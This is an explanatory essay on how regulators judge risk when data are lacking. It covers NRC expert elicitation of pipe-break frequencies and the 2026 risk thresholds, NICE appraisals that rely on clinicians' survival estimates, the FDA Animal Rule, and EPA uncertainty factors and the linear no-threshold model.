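Using several independent barriers limits the harm from a bad estimate. Suppose a plant relies on a single barrier, and experts put its chance of failing when needed at one in a million. If the barrier in fact always fails, the risk is a million times higher than they estimated. Now suppose the plant has three independent barriers, and experts give each a 1 in 100 chance of failing. The estimated chance that all three fail is again one in a million, but if one of them in fact always fails, the risk rises only a hundredfold,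 to 1 in 10,000.

The smaller claims are also easier to check. By the 3/*p* formula, about 300 trials without a failure can support a claim of 1 in 100, while a claim of one in a million needs about three million. But multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities together still assumes that they fail independently. An earthquake could damage all three at once, just as the separately written versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Defence in depth therefore replaces one very large untested claim with a smaller one about shared causes of failure.

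### Twelve experts and a broken pipe

NRC applied these principles in the early 2000s, when it began work on 50.46a, an alternative rule that would relax emergency cooling requirements for the largest pipe breaks in water-cooled reactors. If a pipe breaks and the water escapes, which is called a loss-of-coolant accident, emergency pumps must replace the water before the fuel overheats. NRC requires plants to show that their emergency cooling can handle every size of break, up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe with water pouring from both ends. Engineers widely regard that rupture as extremely unlikely. To develop the alternative rule, NRC needed to know how often breaks of each size occur.

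The usual methods, counting past failures and modelling crack growth, could not provide the answer. Plants had experienced small breaks but no larger ones, and the computer models could not represent everything that might cause a pipe to fail. NRC therefore turned to expert elicitation and published the results in 2008 in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process*.

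The staff first tried the procedure on themselves. They then chose 12 panellists from reactor manufacturers, an operating company, engineering consultancies, American national laboratories, the Swedish regulator and a German safety organisation. The panel met to break the problem into parts and practise giving probabilities. It also defined several "base cases", particular pipes with specified materials and operating conditions. A few members calculated how often these pipes would break, some from operating records and others from models of crack growth.

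Each panellist then chose a base case and estimated, as a ratio, how much more or less often other pipes would break. They gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every ratio, with their reasons. They worked on their answers at home, spent a day each being interviewed, and could revise their answers after a final group meeting.

The organisers deliberately gave the experts a number to anchor on, which organisers usually try to avoid. Judging that one pipe is three times as likely to break as another is probably easier than judging whether a pipe breaks once in ten million years. But an error in a base case carries over into every ratio built on it. Panellists also answered only the questions they felt qualified for, and several covered just one of the two reactor types, so some estimates came from fewer than 12 people.

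The panel estimated averages for the American fleet in normal operation. It left out earthquakes, stuck valves and objects dropped from cranes, and it assumed that plants would continue to run much as they had before. These were its combined estimates for breaks of at least the stated diameter, per plant per year, at an average plant age of 25 years:

| Reactor and break size | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
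|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurised water, 7 inches | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Pressurised water, 14 inches | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Pressurised water, 31 inches | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Boiling water, 7 inches | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Boiling water, 18 inches | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Boiling water, 41 inches | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

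For the largest break in a pressurised-water reactor, the mean frequency is one break in about 34 million years and the median is one in about 830 million. The panellists agreed fairly well about what makes pipes fail, including which kinds of corrosion matter most and why welds are the most likely place for a crack. They disagreed widely about the numbers, and the confidence intervals that NRC calculated to show this disagreement span up to a factor of a thousand.

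NRC could compare the panel's estimates with the operating record for small breaks, but not for large ones, which had no record. For small breaks in boiling-water reactors, the panel's mean was 6.5 per 10,000 years of operation, and the observed rate was 5.5. In pressurised-water reactors the mean was 7.3 per 1,000 years, about twice the observed 3.6, partly because the panel expected more trouble from one type of corrosion. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the panellists knew most of the record and many used it as their starting point.

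### Where to draw the line

The combined estimates depended more on the method of aggregation than on any other choice the analysts tested. For its main results, NRC widened the ranges of the most confident panellists and took the geometric mean of the panel's estimates, which was close to the middle of the panel. When the analysts instead used the arithmetic mean, or averaged the panellists' whole distributions with equal weight, the combined means and 95th percentiles were significantly higher. NRC declined to recommend one set of numbers for every purpose and left the choice to users, though it admitted that this placed an extra burden on them.

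The first of those users, NRC's own staff, had to set a "transition break size" for the proposed rule. Breaks up to that size would remain subject to all existing requirements. For larger breaks, plants could replace some pessimistic assumptions in their safety analysis with realistic ones. The staff considered all the sensitivity studies together when choosing the size, rather than relying on the main estimates alone.

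The figures for boiling-water reactors show how much could depend on this. Suppose the staff had wanted to set the transition at the pipe size where breaks become rarer than 1 in 100,000 per year. The mean estimate drops below that limit somewhere between about 3 and 7 inches, but the 95th percentile does so only between 7 and 18 inches. The other methods of aggregation would move both boundaries towards larger pipes.

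The proposed rule would still have required plants to analyse the largest break. If the experts had been far too optimistic, plants would still have had emergency cooling, but with a smaller safety margin. This is a sensible use for an estimate that nobody can check, because the judgement changes how cautious the analysis must be without removing the protection.

NRC abandoned the unfinished rule in 2016. It revived the idea in 2024, partly because plants wanted to use more highly enriched fuel and keep it in the reactor longer. By then the panel's knowledge was 20 years old, and NRC commissioned a new study to check whether the estimates still held.

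### Checking the estimates after twenty years

Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues published the results in February 2025 in *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates*. They simulated cracks in four welds with newer software and analysed operating experience up to mid-2024. Both methods gave frequencies at or below the original estimates. For the three largest categories of break, the operating experience implied frequencies lower by at least a factor of ten. Bengt Lydell, one of the five authors, had also served on the original panel.

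The second method is less independent of the panel than it sounds. Since there were still no large breaks to count, Sallaberry and colleagues counted precursors, such as cracks and leaks. The frequency of breaks, *F*, equals the frequency of precursors, *λ*, multiplied by the probability *c* that a precursor leads to a break:

*F* = *λc*.

The new data gave an updated value of *λ*. For *c*, the researchers went back to the elicitation and divided the panel's median break frequency by the median precursor frequency of the time. In terms of medians, the new estimate is therefore

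*F*₂₀₂₄ = *F*₂₀₀₄ × (*λ*₂₀₂₄/*λ*₂₀₀₄).

The updated estimate is the panel's own number, adjusted for the change in how often cracks and leaks occur. If these precursors have become ten times rarer, the estimate falls tenfold, whether the original was accurate or a hundred times too low. The method does show that pipes have been in better condition, which Sallaberry and colleagues attribute to changes in water chemistry, more inspections, tougher materials and treatments that reduce stress in the welds. Many panellists had expected the industry to bring one important kind of corrosion under control within about 15 years, and that forecast seems to have held up well. But the reduction mostly reflects the condition of the pipes, and is little evidence of whether the panel had judged correctly how often a crack becomes a break.

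The simulations did not reuse *c*, so they are a more independent check, but they could not reach the lowest frequencies. For a weld on the largest pipe of a pressurised-water reactor, the researchers simulated 5,000 histories in which a crack formed. None led to a loss-of-coolant accident if operators responded to detectable leaks. Only about 1.7% of such welds would develop a crack in 80 years, so the 5,000 histories represented about 286,000 welds. The 3/*n* formula gives an upper limit of about 1 in 100,000 for the whole period, or roughly 4 in 10 million per year when spread over 25 years.

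The original panel members who calculated this base case estimated the frequency of even a small break at 25 years as between about 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 billion per year. The new upper limit is at the top of that range, so it is consistent with all their estimates and cannot be used to tell which was closest, even though they differ by a factor of about ten thousand. Running more than 5,000 simulations without a break would lower the limit.

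Some simulated breaks did occur in the other three welds. In one pipe of a pressurised-water reactor, the first small break appeared after about 35 years and larger ones after about 75. The frequencies were within or below the range of the original calculations, and regular inspections reduced them by several orders of magnitude. In a 12-inch pipe of a boiling-water reactor, a few welds broke at the first step because the software had combined deep cracks with heavy loads and weak metal. Sallaberry and colleagues think this was probably unrealistic, but the result still fell in the lower part of the original range. They generally chose assumptions that made cracks form and grow faster, which strengthens the finding, but they left out metal fatigue because earlier work suggested it mattered less.

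They concluded only that neither the new models nor 20 more years of experience gave a reason to raise the estimates. That may be enough to support a rule that would have kept emergency cooling in place for every break, but it would be much weaker support for removing the protection.

### "Credible, realistic risks"

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing NRC to carry out a wholesale revision of its regulations. NRC was to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" where feasible, so that safety assessments would focus on "credible, realistic risks". It responded in July 2026 with a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which includes the provisions on enriched fuel. According to NRC's February schedule, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), the final rule was due on 23 November 2026, but the proposal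 came out almost three months later than scheduled.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter to NRC's chairman, described how the thresholds would work. They apply to initiating events, such as a broken pipe, that could start an accident:

| Frequency per reactor-year | What the applicant would have to do |
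|---|---|
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Show with traditional, cautious methods that the safety systems can cope |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Use realistic methods, and show adequate defence in depth and safety margins |
| Below 1 in a million | Nothing, unless another regulation requires it |

To allow for uncertainty, applicants would compare the upper 95% confidence bound on the frequency, rather than the best estimate, with the first two thresholds. This helps protect against overconfidence, provided the bound reflects the actual uncertainty.

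Supporters of the reform have a reasonable case. NRC wrote many of its requirements for large water-cooled reactors, and small or unusual designs may carry different and sometimes lower risks. With clear thresholds, an applicant knows in advance what it has to prove, and a regulator cannot keep demanding analysis of ever more remote accidents. In its draft analysis, NRC estimates that the whole package would save it and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting.

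Although the thresholds are described as data-backed, there is too little operating experience to show that an event falls below them. The world's power reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. If a type of event had never occurred in that time, the 3/*n* formula would rule out only frequencies above about 1.5 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which is not low enough to meet the first threshold. Meeting the second would take three million reactor-years without such an event. New designs have hardly any operating record. In practice, applicants would have to use models, data on individual components and expert judgement to show that an event is too rare to matter.

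In the panel's main pipe-break estimates, the 95th percentile for a 14-inch break in a pressurised-water reactor is 5.8 in 10 million, below the one-in-a-million threshold. If a different method of aggregation doubled that figure, it would exceed the threshold. The choice between two kinds of average could then determine whether an applicant had to consider the break at all, unless another regulation required it. The same estimates mattered less in the proposed rule 50.46a, which kept even the largest break in the analysis.

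The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the reform and welcomed the discipline that thresholds would bring, but it suggested adding criteria for how bad the consequences of an event could be. It warned that such broad changes, made so quickly, could contradict each other or introduce new weaknesses. The committee also questioned the NRC staff's assumption, in the draft guidance, that any plant that meets the standard licensing regulations has enough defence in depth. It argued that this is true of the large water-cooled reactors for which NRC wrote those regulations, but not obviously true of new designs. Estimates are most likely to be wrong where there is least experience, so a separate check on the barriers would be most valuable for these new designs.

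The order also reopened the question that Weinberg had illustrated with his mice. The president told NRC to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that harm from radiation is proportional to the dose, however small, and the principle that plants should keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". According to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), NRC has proposed deleting the "reasonably achievable" wording while keeping the exposure limits based on the linear model. The model thus remains a default assumption, a cautious rule that a regulator uses in place of missing data.

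Another reform would bring more measurements into licensing. In October 2026 the NRC completed a rule that lets companies support a commercial licence application with analyses and test data from demonstration reactors run by the Departments of Energy and War. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants must still identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. A demonstration can show how hot a new fuel gets or how fast a new coolant corrodes steel, which a company might otherwise have had to estimate from expert judgement. It shows very little about rare accidents, because three years of trouble-free running can rule out, with 95% confidence, only the kinds of accident that would happen more than about once a year.

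## How do health agencies decide when trials are missing or unfinished?

Two bodies normally have to approve a new medicine before patients in England can get it through the National Health Service (NHS). A medicines regulator decides whether it is safe and effective enough to sell. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether it is worth its cost, a task called health technology assessment. NICE usually decides this around the time the medicine goes on sale. By then, a cancer trial may have followed patients for only a year or two, although the medicine's value depends on how many of them will still be alive ten years later.

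### How a survival curve decides a verdict

NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, or two years at half of full quality. The main figure in an appraisal is the extra cost of the new treatment divided by the extra QALYs it brings:

ratio = (cost of new − cost of old)/(QALYs from new − QALYs from old).

The NHS has a fixed budget, so money spent on one treatment is unavailable for other patients. In its manual, as updated in March 2026, NICE (2022) treats £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY as the usual limit for most treatments. NICE sets no automatic cut-off, but as the cost per QALY rises through that range, its committee pays more attention to how certain that estimate is.

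The QALYs in this ratio cover patients' whole lives, so most of them may come after the trial ends. If 70% of patients in a trial are alive after 18 months and they keep dying at the same rate, about 30% will be alive at five years and 9% at ten. If the treatment has instead cured some of them, the survival curve flattens, and 55% might be alive at both dates. Oakley, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Support Document 26*, warn that curves can look almost identical during the trial and differ substantially afterwards.

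A hypothetical treatment for children costs £250,000 more than the old one, and each cured child gains 60 years of life. NICE normally discounts future health by 3.5% a year, so the 60 years count as about 25. At 80% of full quality, they are worth 20 QALYs. If the new treatment cures 40 more children in every 100 than the old one, the average gain is 8 QALYs, at £31,250 per QALY. If it cures 35 more, the average gain is 7 QALYs, at about £35,700 each, which is just above NICE's range. A trial with 80 patients could not reliably distinguish between these two cure rates, even if it lasted long enough to show who had been cured.

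Companies therefore ask clinicians which curve is plausible, how long the benefit will last and how patients would do on the old treatment. If the clinicians answer with probability distributions, analysts can run the model thousands of times with values drawn from those distributions and report the share of runs in which the treatment is worth its price.

### What the guidance asks for

NICE accepts estimates elicited from experts when trials, other studies and patient registries cannot supply the evidence, or when its committee considers such estimates appropriate. It warns that they may be biased and are highly uncertain. It prefers structured methods, with full reporting of how the organisers chose the experts and combined their answers. Companies that extrapolate a curve beyond the observed data must show that it makes clinical sense and agrees with outside data. They must also test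 alternatives, such as a benefit that fades over time.

NICE wants more certainty when a treatment would take a larger share of the NHS budget, and it may accept less for rare diseases, for children and for complex new technologies. But it tells committees to be cautious if a company has not produced the best evidence it reasonably could. Like the limits on elicitation at Yucca Mountain, this discourages applicants from creating a gap in the data and then asking experts to fill it.

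NICE cites the reference protocol from Bojke and colleagues, which uses individual interviews and weights the experts equally, as a suitable procedure. They also want organisers to find out why the experts disagree, include experts who did not help design the exercise, and have outsiders review the results. Anyone who departs from the protocol should justify the change and test whether it affects the answer.

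Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) wrote *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* for a task force of ISPOR, an international society for health economics. They compared this protocol with the four best-known general ones. They too found little evidence about which works best, so they did not recommend one over the others. They want each agency to choose a protocol in advance and use it consistently, which would also make it harder for a company to pick whichever method suits its product. They consider elicitation unnecessary when existing data answer the question, and think it may be pointless when experts know too little to narrow the range of plausible values, as with the infection rate of a new virus.

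Oakley and colleagues wrote the most specific advice, which NICE funded but has not adopted as formal guidance. They want experts to give a probability distribution for survival on at least one date beyond the trial data, and to describe how the death rate is likely to change. Asking clinicians only to approve a curve the company has already drawn is not structured elicitation, and it encourages them to anchor on that curve. Oakley and colleagues suggest that a panel may only be able to indicate clearly whether survival will be nearer 10% or 1%. In the example above, a difference of five percentage points was enough to change the verdict, so even a well-run elicitation may leave the committee undecided.

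### Seven specialists and a leukaemia therapy

Tisagenlecleucel, which Novartis sells as Kymriah, treats children and young adults whose leukaemia has returned or resisted other treatment. In this CAR-T therapy, doctors remove some of the patient's immune cells, have them genetically modified to attack the cancer, and return them in a single infusion. The main trial, ELIANA, enrolled 97 patients, 79 of whom received the infusion. It had no comparison group, and its early results covered only 18 months.

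In May 2017, Cope, Ayers and colleagues asked seven specialists to estimate survival at two, three, four and five years, using a procedure adapted from SHELF (*Integrating expert opinion with clinical trial data to extrapolate long-term survival*, 2019). Each specialist received a file of evidence, did a practice exercise and then gave the highest plausible, lowest plausible and most likely values for each year. For each specialist, the researchers fitted a survival curve to the trial results and that specialist's answers, treating the answers as extra data. They then averaged the seven curves. Because they fitted each curve separately, adding specialists would not have made the result look more precise than it was.

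The trial data fitted two types of curve almost equally well. In an anonymous online discussion, the specialists unanimously chose the Gompertz curve, in which the death rate rises or falls by a constant proportion over time. These are the combined estimates and the results that the trial later produced, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Time after infusion | Estimated survival | Later trial result |
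|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 67.5% (49.5–83.1) | 66% (54–76) |
| 3 years | 61.1% (39.5–81.3) | 62.8% (50.7–72.7) |
| 5 years | 54.9% (24.5–80.5) | 55.0% or 62.4% |

Cope and colleagues made the two-year comparison themselves. The three-year result comes from a review, *CAR-T Cell Therapies in B-Cell Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia*, and the five-year results from the abstract in cancer.fr's *Long-Term Clinical Outcomes of Tisagenlecleucel in Pediatric and Young Adult Patients* (2026). The five-year figure is 55.0% if analysts stop counting patients when they receive a later stem cell transplant, and 62.4% if they don't. The estimate almost exactly matched the first figure but was 7.5 points below the second.

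This is a good result, but the specialists were only partly responsible for it. The Gompertz curve gave similar central estimates with and without their numbers. They mainly helped by choosing that curve and narrowing the interval around it. At five years, the interval still ran from about a quarter of patients to four-fifths, so almost any plausible outcome would have fallen inside it. In the hypothetical example, a range of 56 percentage points corresponds to a difference of about 11 QALYs per patient, which is more than the treatment's total benefit.

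The specialists did less well individually. Six of the seven underestimated survival at two years. Two gave lower limits of about 50% for five-year survival, although the lower limit was supposed to be an almost impossible value. According to Medthority, the 95% interval for the 55% result runs from 43% to 66%, so the true rate could well be below their limits. Cope and colleagues suspect that the two misunderstood the question. They also cite an earlier study in which only 11% of clinicians understood survival curves of the kind the panel saw.

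Six of the specialists came from the trial's own network of investigators, and Novartis paid for the study, though the organisers kept the sponsor and the experts anonymous to each other. The panel considered only patients who received the infusion, leaving out those who died or became too ill while waiting for it. The French health technology agency, HAS, reports a median survival of 47.9 months among all 97 patients enrolled, so no more than half were alive at five years. An economic model that applied the panel's estimates to everyone who started the process would overstate the benefit.

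### How often companies use it, and how committees respond

Nearly all companies that make submissions to NICE consult experts, but few do so in a structured way. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 such submissions from 2018 and 2019. Experts supplied evidence in 23 of them, for 173 separate inputs, but only four submissions gave specific details of how the companies obtained that evidence.

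Two newer reviews are available only as conference abstracts, so their classification of each case is hard to check. *Structured Expert Elicitation for Long-Term Survival Estimates in NICE Appraisals* (Thurgar, Hopmans Galofre and colleagues, 2026) examined appraisals that NICE published in about the first 14 months after *Technical Support Document 26* appeared. Long-term survival was a key issue in 47 of them, and companies used structured elicitation in four. Two committees named the lack of structured elicitation as a weakness. Many of these companies had probably prepared their submissions before the document came out, so the document's full effect may take longer to show.

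Rupniewska, Mehboob and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Acceptability of Structured Expert Elicitation in NICE Technology Appraisals*, searched for every NICE evaluation that had used the technique and found 29, all but two from the past five years. Committees discussed the elicitation in only eight of these and accepted it fully or in part in six. One committee rejected it because the methods and results were uncertain, and because the company had used elicited values for only one of the two treatments being compared. The second objection was sound, because experts' optimism or pessimism can badly distort a comparison if it affects only one side. In another case, the committee preferred a different set of survival curves and did not discuss the elicitation further.

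These numbers are too small to establish an acceptance rate, but committees do not seem to object to elicited evidence in principle. Companies may avoid it for other reasons. A structured elicitation takes time and can produce a wide distribution that weakens the case for the product, whereas a friendly advisory board may endorse the company's preferred curve.

### How close were the clinicians?

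Because trials continue after NICE has decided, researchers can later compare clinicians' estimates with the results. Two reviews from the consultancy Costello Medical, again conference abstracts, have done this. In both, an estimate counts as accurate if it was within about five percentage points of the trial result.

| | Common solid cancers | Blood cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisals found | 49 | 40 |
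| Appraisals that could be checked | 9 | 8 |
| Estimates compared | 26 | 89 |
| Within about 5 points | 13 | 66 |
| Too low | 12 | 13 |
| Too high | 1 | 10 |

*Why TSD26 Matters* (Beale, Freeman and Porteous, 2025) covers breast, lung, prostate and bowel cancer, and *Bridging the Gap* (Gahan, Law and colleagues, 2026) covers blood cancers. Across both reviews, 79 of the 115 estimates (69%) were close to the later result. Of the other 36, 25 were too low.

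Clinicians seem to have been more pessimistic than the trials justified, especially about solid cancers. If they underestimate survival on a new treatment but not on the old one, NICE may reject a treatment worth paying for. But the selection of cases could explain some of the pattern. Most appraisals could not be checked because the company had redacted the estimates or no later data were available, and companies may publish long-term results sooner when patients are doing well. The 26 estimates from nine appraisals are also far from independent, since a panel that is too pessimistic about survival at three years will probably be too pessimistic at five.

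Beale and colleagues' data do not support their conclusion in favor of structured elicitation, because clinicians gave most of the opinions in telephone conferences or advisory boards, and the review had no structured group for comparison. Gahan and colleagues found no difference between methods, but with only eight appraisals they could easily have missed one. Both teams assessed only the clinicians' best estimates, so they did not test the clinicians' calibration.

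### Paying now, deciding later

If a NICE committee cannot decide because the data are immature, it can recommend a medicine under managed access, a form of conditional approval that depends on collecting further evidence. The medicine must have a plausible chance of being worth its price, and the company must be able to collect data that could resolve the uncertainty within five years, without undue burden. Meanwhile, the NHS pays a temporary price from a separate fund.

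The agreement sets out which data the company must collect, and a group of representatives from NICE, the NHS, the company and the organisations holding the data checks progress. When the agreement ends, NICE appraises the medicine again. If the committee does not recommend it, new patients can no longer get it through the NHS. NICE can also withdraw its recommendation if the company breaks its data commitments and cannot fix the problem, fails to make a full submission, or collects evidence that contradicts the original assumptions.

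In 2018 NICE recommended tisagenlecleucel only through the Cancer Drugs Fund, partly because long-term data were scarce. By the time of NICE's *Tisagenlecleucel for treating relapsed or refractory B-cell acute lymphoblastic leukaemia* (2024), the trial had a median follow-up of 79.4 months, and data from NHS patients showed similar survival. The committee recommended the therapy for routine use under a confidential commercial arrangement.

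To extend the curve further, the company still relied on clinicians' estimates of how many patients the therapy cures. A clinical expert told the committee that doctors can safely call a patient cured only after about seven years without a recurrence or similar event. The committee thought the number of cures was still too uncertain to justify lowering the discount rate to 1.5%. At that rate, the 60 years of life in the earlier example would count as about 39 instead of 25.

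The most difficult question, how patients would have done without the therapy, also remained open after six years of data. ELIANA had no comparison group, so the committee had to estimate the answer. The company used a study of an older drug, blinatumomab, that implied a cure rate of 11.4%. The academics who reviewed the submission preferred another study, which implied 23.4%. If the treatment in the hypothetical example cured 50% of patients, these two figures would give ratios of about £32,400 and £47,000 per QALY.

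The NICE committee chose the company's study, but because of the remaining uncertainty it set a limit of around £20,000 per QALY, the bottom of the range at the time. This limit was less strict than the example suggests, because NICE multiplied each QALY by 1.7 to reflect the severity of the disease. More follow-up of treated patients could never have answered this question, and it had also become harder to answer because doctors used the older drug differently once the therapy arrived. An agency that grants conditional approval therefore has to ask at the start whether the promised data will address its main doubt, and whether widespread use of the treatment will make the comparison it needs impossible.

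### Price and catastrophe

NICE can accept the risks of working this way because the harm from its mistakes is limited. Paying for a disappointing treatment or rejecting a good one can lead to deaths, but NICE can correct either mistake for future patients. Errors in different appraisals also partly offset each other, unless they are all in the same direction.

A catastrophic accident differs in each of these respects. One wrong decision can cause irreversible harm that later correct decisions do not make up for. Estimates must also be far more precise. An error of five percentage points is tolerable when true survival is 55%, but it would make an estimate worthless for judging whether an accident is rarer than one in a million. Conditional approval also gives much weaker protection, because a reactor's accident-free record adds very little evidence about rare accidents, whereas every patient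 who receives a new cancer drug adds to the evidence about survival.

NICE treats safety differently from value for money. It pays for a treatment whose value is uncertain while data are collected, but it will withdraw a recommendation, at least temporarily, if the treatment's safety becomes uncertain. NICE's experience therefore supports using expert judgement to estimate benefits and costs within known limits, but it is a poor precedent for accepting the same quality of evidence about a possible disaster.

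### When nobody can run the human trial

Medicines regulators face a different problem with treatments for anthrax, nerve gas or radiation sickness. Researchers cannot ethically expose volunteers to a lethal agent, and natural cases are usually too rare for a trial. In 2002 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted the Animal Rule, which lets it approve such treatments on evidence of effectiveness from animals. The applicant has to meet four main conditions:

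- Scientists understand reasonably well how the agent causes harm and how the treatment prevents it.
- The treatment works in more than one animal species whose response should predict the human one, or in a single species that is a sufficiently well-established model.
- The animal studies measure something clearly related to the benefit people want, usually survival.
- Data on how the drug behaves in animals and people allow researchers to choose an effective human dose.

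The FDA's Animal Rule lets animal studies replace only the human evidence of effectiveness. Companies must still test safety in people, which they can do by giving the drug to healthy volunteers. They must also plan to study its effectiveness in people if an attack or outbreak makes this possible, and tell patients that the evidence of effectiveness comes from animals. The FDA cannot use the rule if human trials of effectiveness are ethical and feasible.

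The FDA's Animal Rule is a stricter substitute for a human trial than expert opinion alone, because the animal studies it requires are real experiments that can fail. Experts still have to judge whether the animals resemble people closely enough. Smallpox no longer exists in nature, so nobody could test the drug tecovirimat against it in patients. The FDA approved the drug under the rule in 2018, after it greatly improved survival in monkeys and rabbits infected with related viruses. Outbreaks of mpox, a related disease, later made human trials possible. In August 2024 the US National Institutes of Health reported that tecovirimat had not healed patients' sores faster than a placebo in a trial of 597 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

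The result does not prove that the drug would fail against smallpox, because mpox is a different disease and too few patients died for the trial to show an effect on survival. Researchers working with animals can also start treatment at a fixed time after infection, while patients usually arrive already ill. Still, the trial is a warning that a large effect in two animal species may not occur in people, and it shows why the FDA asks for human studies as soon as they become possible.

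Treatments designed for a single patient cannot go through a conventional trial, because there is nobody else to enrol. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing therapy made for his mutation. That November two senior FDA officials, Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, described a "plausible mechanism" pathway for such cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A developer would have to identify the biological fault, aim the treatment at it, and confirm that the treatment reached its target. Patients would then have to improve compared with the well-documented normal course of their disease. After success in several consecutive patients, the FDA could approve the product, and the developer would keep collecting data on lasting benefit and unexpected harm.

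This pathway is easiest to justify when an untreated patient would almost certainly deteriorate, because a clear recovery is then hard to attribute to chance. Safety is harder to establish with so few people. If five patients had no serious side effects, regulators could rule out, with 95% confidence, only serious side effects that affect more than about 45% of patients.

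## How does environmental regulation act without experiments on people?

A medicines regulator can ask volunteers to take a new drug because they or later patients may benefit, but nobody benefits from breathing soot or drinking solvent, and many of the diseases these cause take decades to develop. Agencies that limit pollution therefore use studies of animals and of people exposed to the substance at work or at home, and they rely on fixed assumptions where that evidence is lacking.

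### From rats to a daily dose

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divides risk assessment into four steps, which its deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, described in *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (2026). Assessors first decide whether a chemical can cause harm, and then how the harm grows with the dose. Next they estimate how much of the chemical people take in, and finally they combine the results into an estimate of risk.

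Evidence for the first two steps comes mainly from toxicologists and epidemiologists. Toxicologists give groups of rats or mice different doses, most of them far above what people would encounter, because a small effect would not show up in a few hundred animals. Epidemiologists compare people whose exposure differs, such as workers in different parts of a factory. This gives direct evidence about humans, but people in dirtier jobs or cities may also smoke more or earn less, and it is easy to mistake the effects of smoking or poverty for effects of the pollutant. Neither group can measure what a very low dose does, because the effect is too small to detect without a huge number of subjects, just as Weinberg would have needed billions of mice.

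EPA relies on default assumptions where evidence is missing. For harms other than cancer, it normally assumes that the body can tolerate a small enough dose. Assessors take the highest dose that caused no detectable harm in animal studies and divide it by uncertainty factors, usually ten for each gap in the evidence. The result is the reference dose, an estimate of the daily amount a person could take in for life without appreciable risk.

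Suppose that rats showed no harm from 5 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight per day in a 90-day study. The assessors divide by ten because people may be more sensitive than rats, by ten because some people are more sensitive than others, and by ten because the study was so short:

5/(10 × 10 × 10) = 0.005 milligrams per kilogram per day.

For a 70-kilogram adult, that is 0.35 milligrams a day. If even the lowest dose had harmed the rats, the assessors would have divided by a further factor of up to ten.

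The tenfold safety factors are conventions. In 1954 two toxicologists at the FDA, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, proposed a hundredfold margin between animals and people, which agencies later explained as ten times ten. If researchers measure how quickly rats and people clear a particular chemical from the body, assessors can use those measurements in place of part of the default.

Fotouhi objects that when cautious assumptions are "stacked on top of each other", the estimated safe level can end up far too low. The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose the factor needed for each of the three gaps varies lognormally across chemicals, independently of the other two, and that about three is enough for half of chemicals and ten is enough for 95%. A combined factor of 230 would then be enough for 95% of chemicals, and the usual 1,000 would be enough for about 99.8%. But if each factor of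 ten is enough for only 80% of chemicals, 1,000 is enough for only about 93%. Whether the default is too cautious therefore depends on how often each factor of ten is large enough, which assessors can check for chemicals studied in both animals and people.

Other critics think the method protects too little. The Program on Reproductive Health and the Environment (2025) at the University of California, San Francisco, objects to treating the risk below a supposedly safe dose as negligible. It wants EPA to assume some probability of harm at ordinary exposures unless strong evidence shows otherwise.

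### A straight line to zero

For most substances that cause cancer, EPA already makes that assumption. Under the linear no-threshold model, assessors draw a straight line from the effects seen at high doses down to zero:

extra risk = slope × dose.

Radiation is the best-known case. Data from high doses, much of it from survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan, suggest that one sievert raises a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer by about five percentage points. If risk rises in a straight line with dose, a thousandth of that dose adds a risk of 5 in 100,000, or 50 extra deaths among a million people. Around 200,000 of those people would die of cancer anyway, and that figure could easily vary by several hundred through chance alone. Researchers therefore could not tell from death records whether the radiation had caused 50 deaths or none.

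Defenders of the model argue that a single damaged cell can start a tumour, and that a small dose adds to damage that is already occurring. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* describes the model as scientifically established and internationally accepted. Opponents reply that cells repair most damage, and that high doses may cause cancer partly by overwhelming this repair. Susan Goldhaber's *In Assessing Cancer Risk It's Time to Follow the Science*, written for an advocacy group, calls the model flawed and complains that agencies have relied on it for more than six decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's July 2026 proposal would narrow where the model applies, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules*.

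Researchers can sometimes make progress on a particular chemical by studying how it causes cancer. EPA's 2005 guidelines allow assessors to drop the assumption that risk falls in a straight line to zero dose if they have good evidence that tumours appear only above some dose. Formaldehyde, a gas that many wood products give off, is the current test case. In December 2025 EPA published a draft with a threshold of 0.3 parts per million. AIHA's *EPA Proposes Threshold for Formaldehyde Risk* (2025) reports that EPA no longer expects to find an unreasonable risk to workers in some uses where it had found one before.

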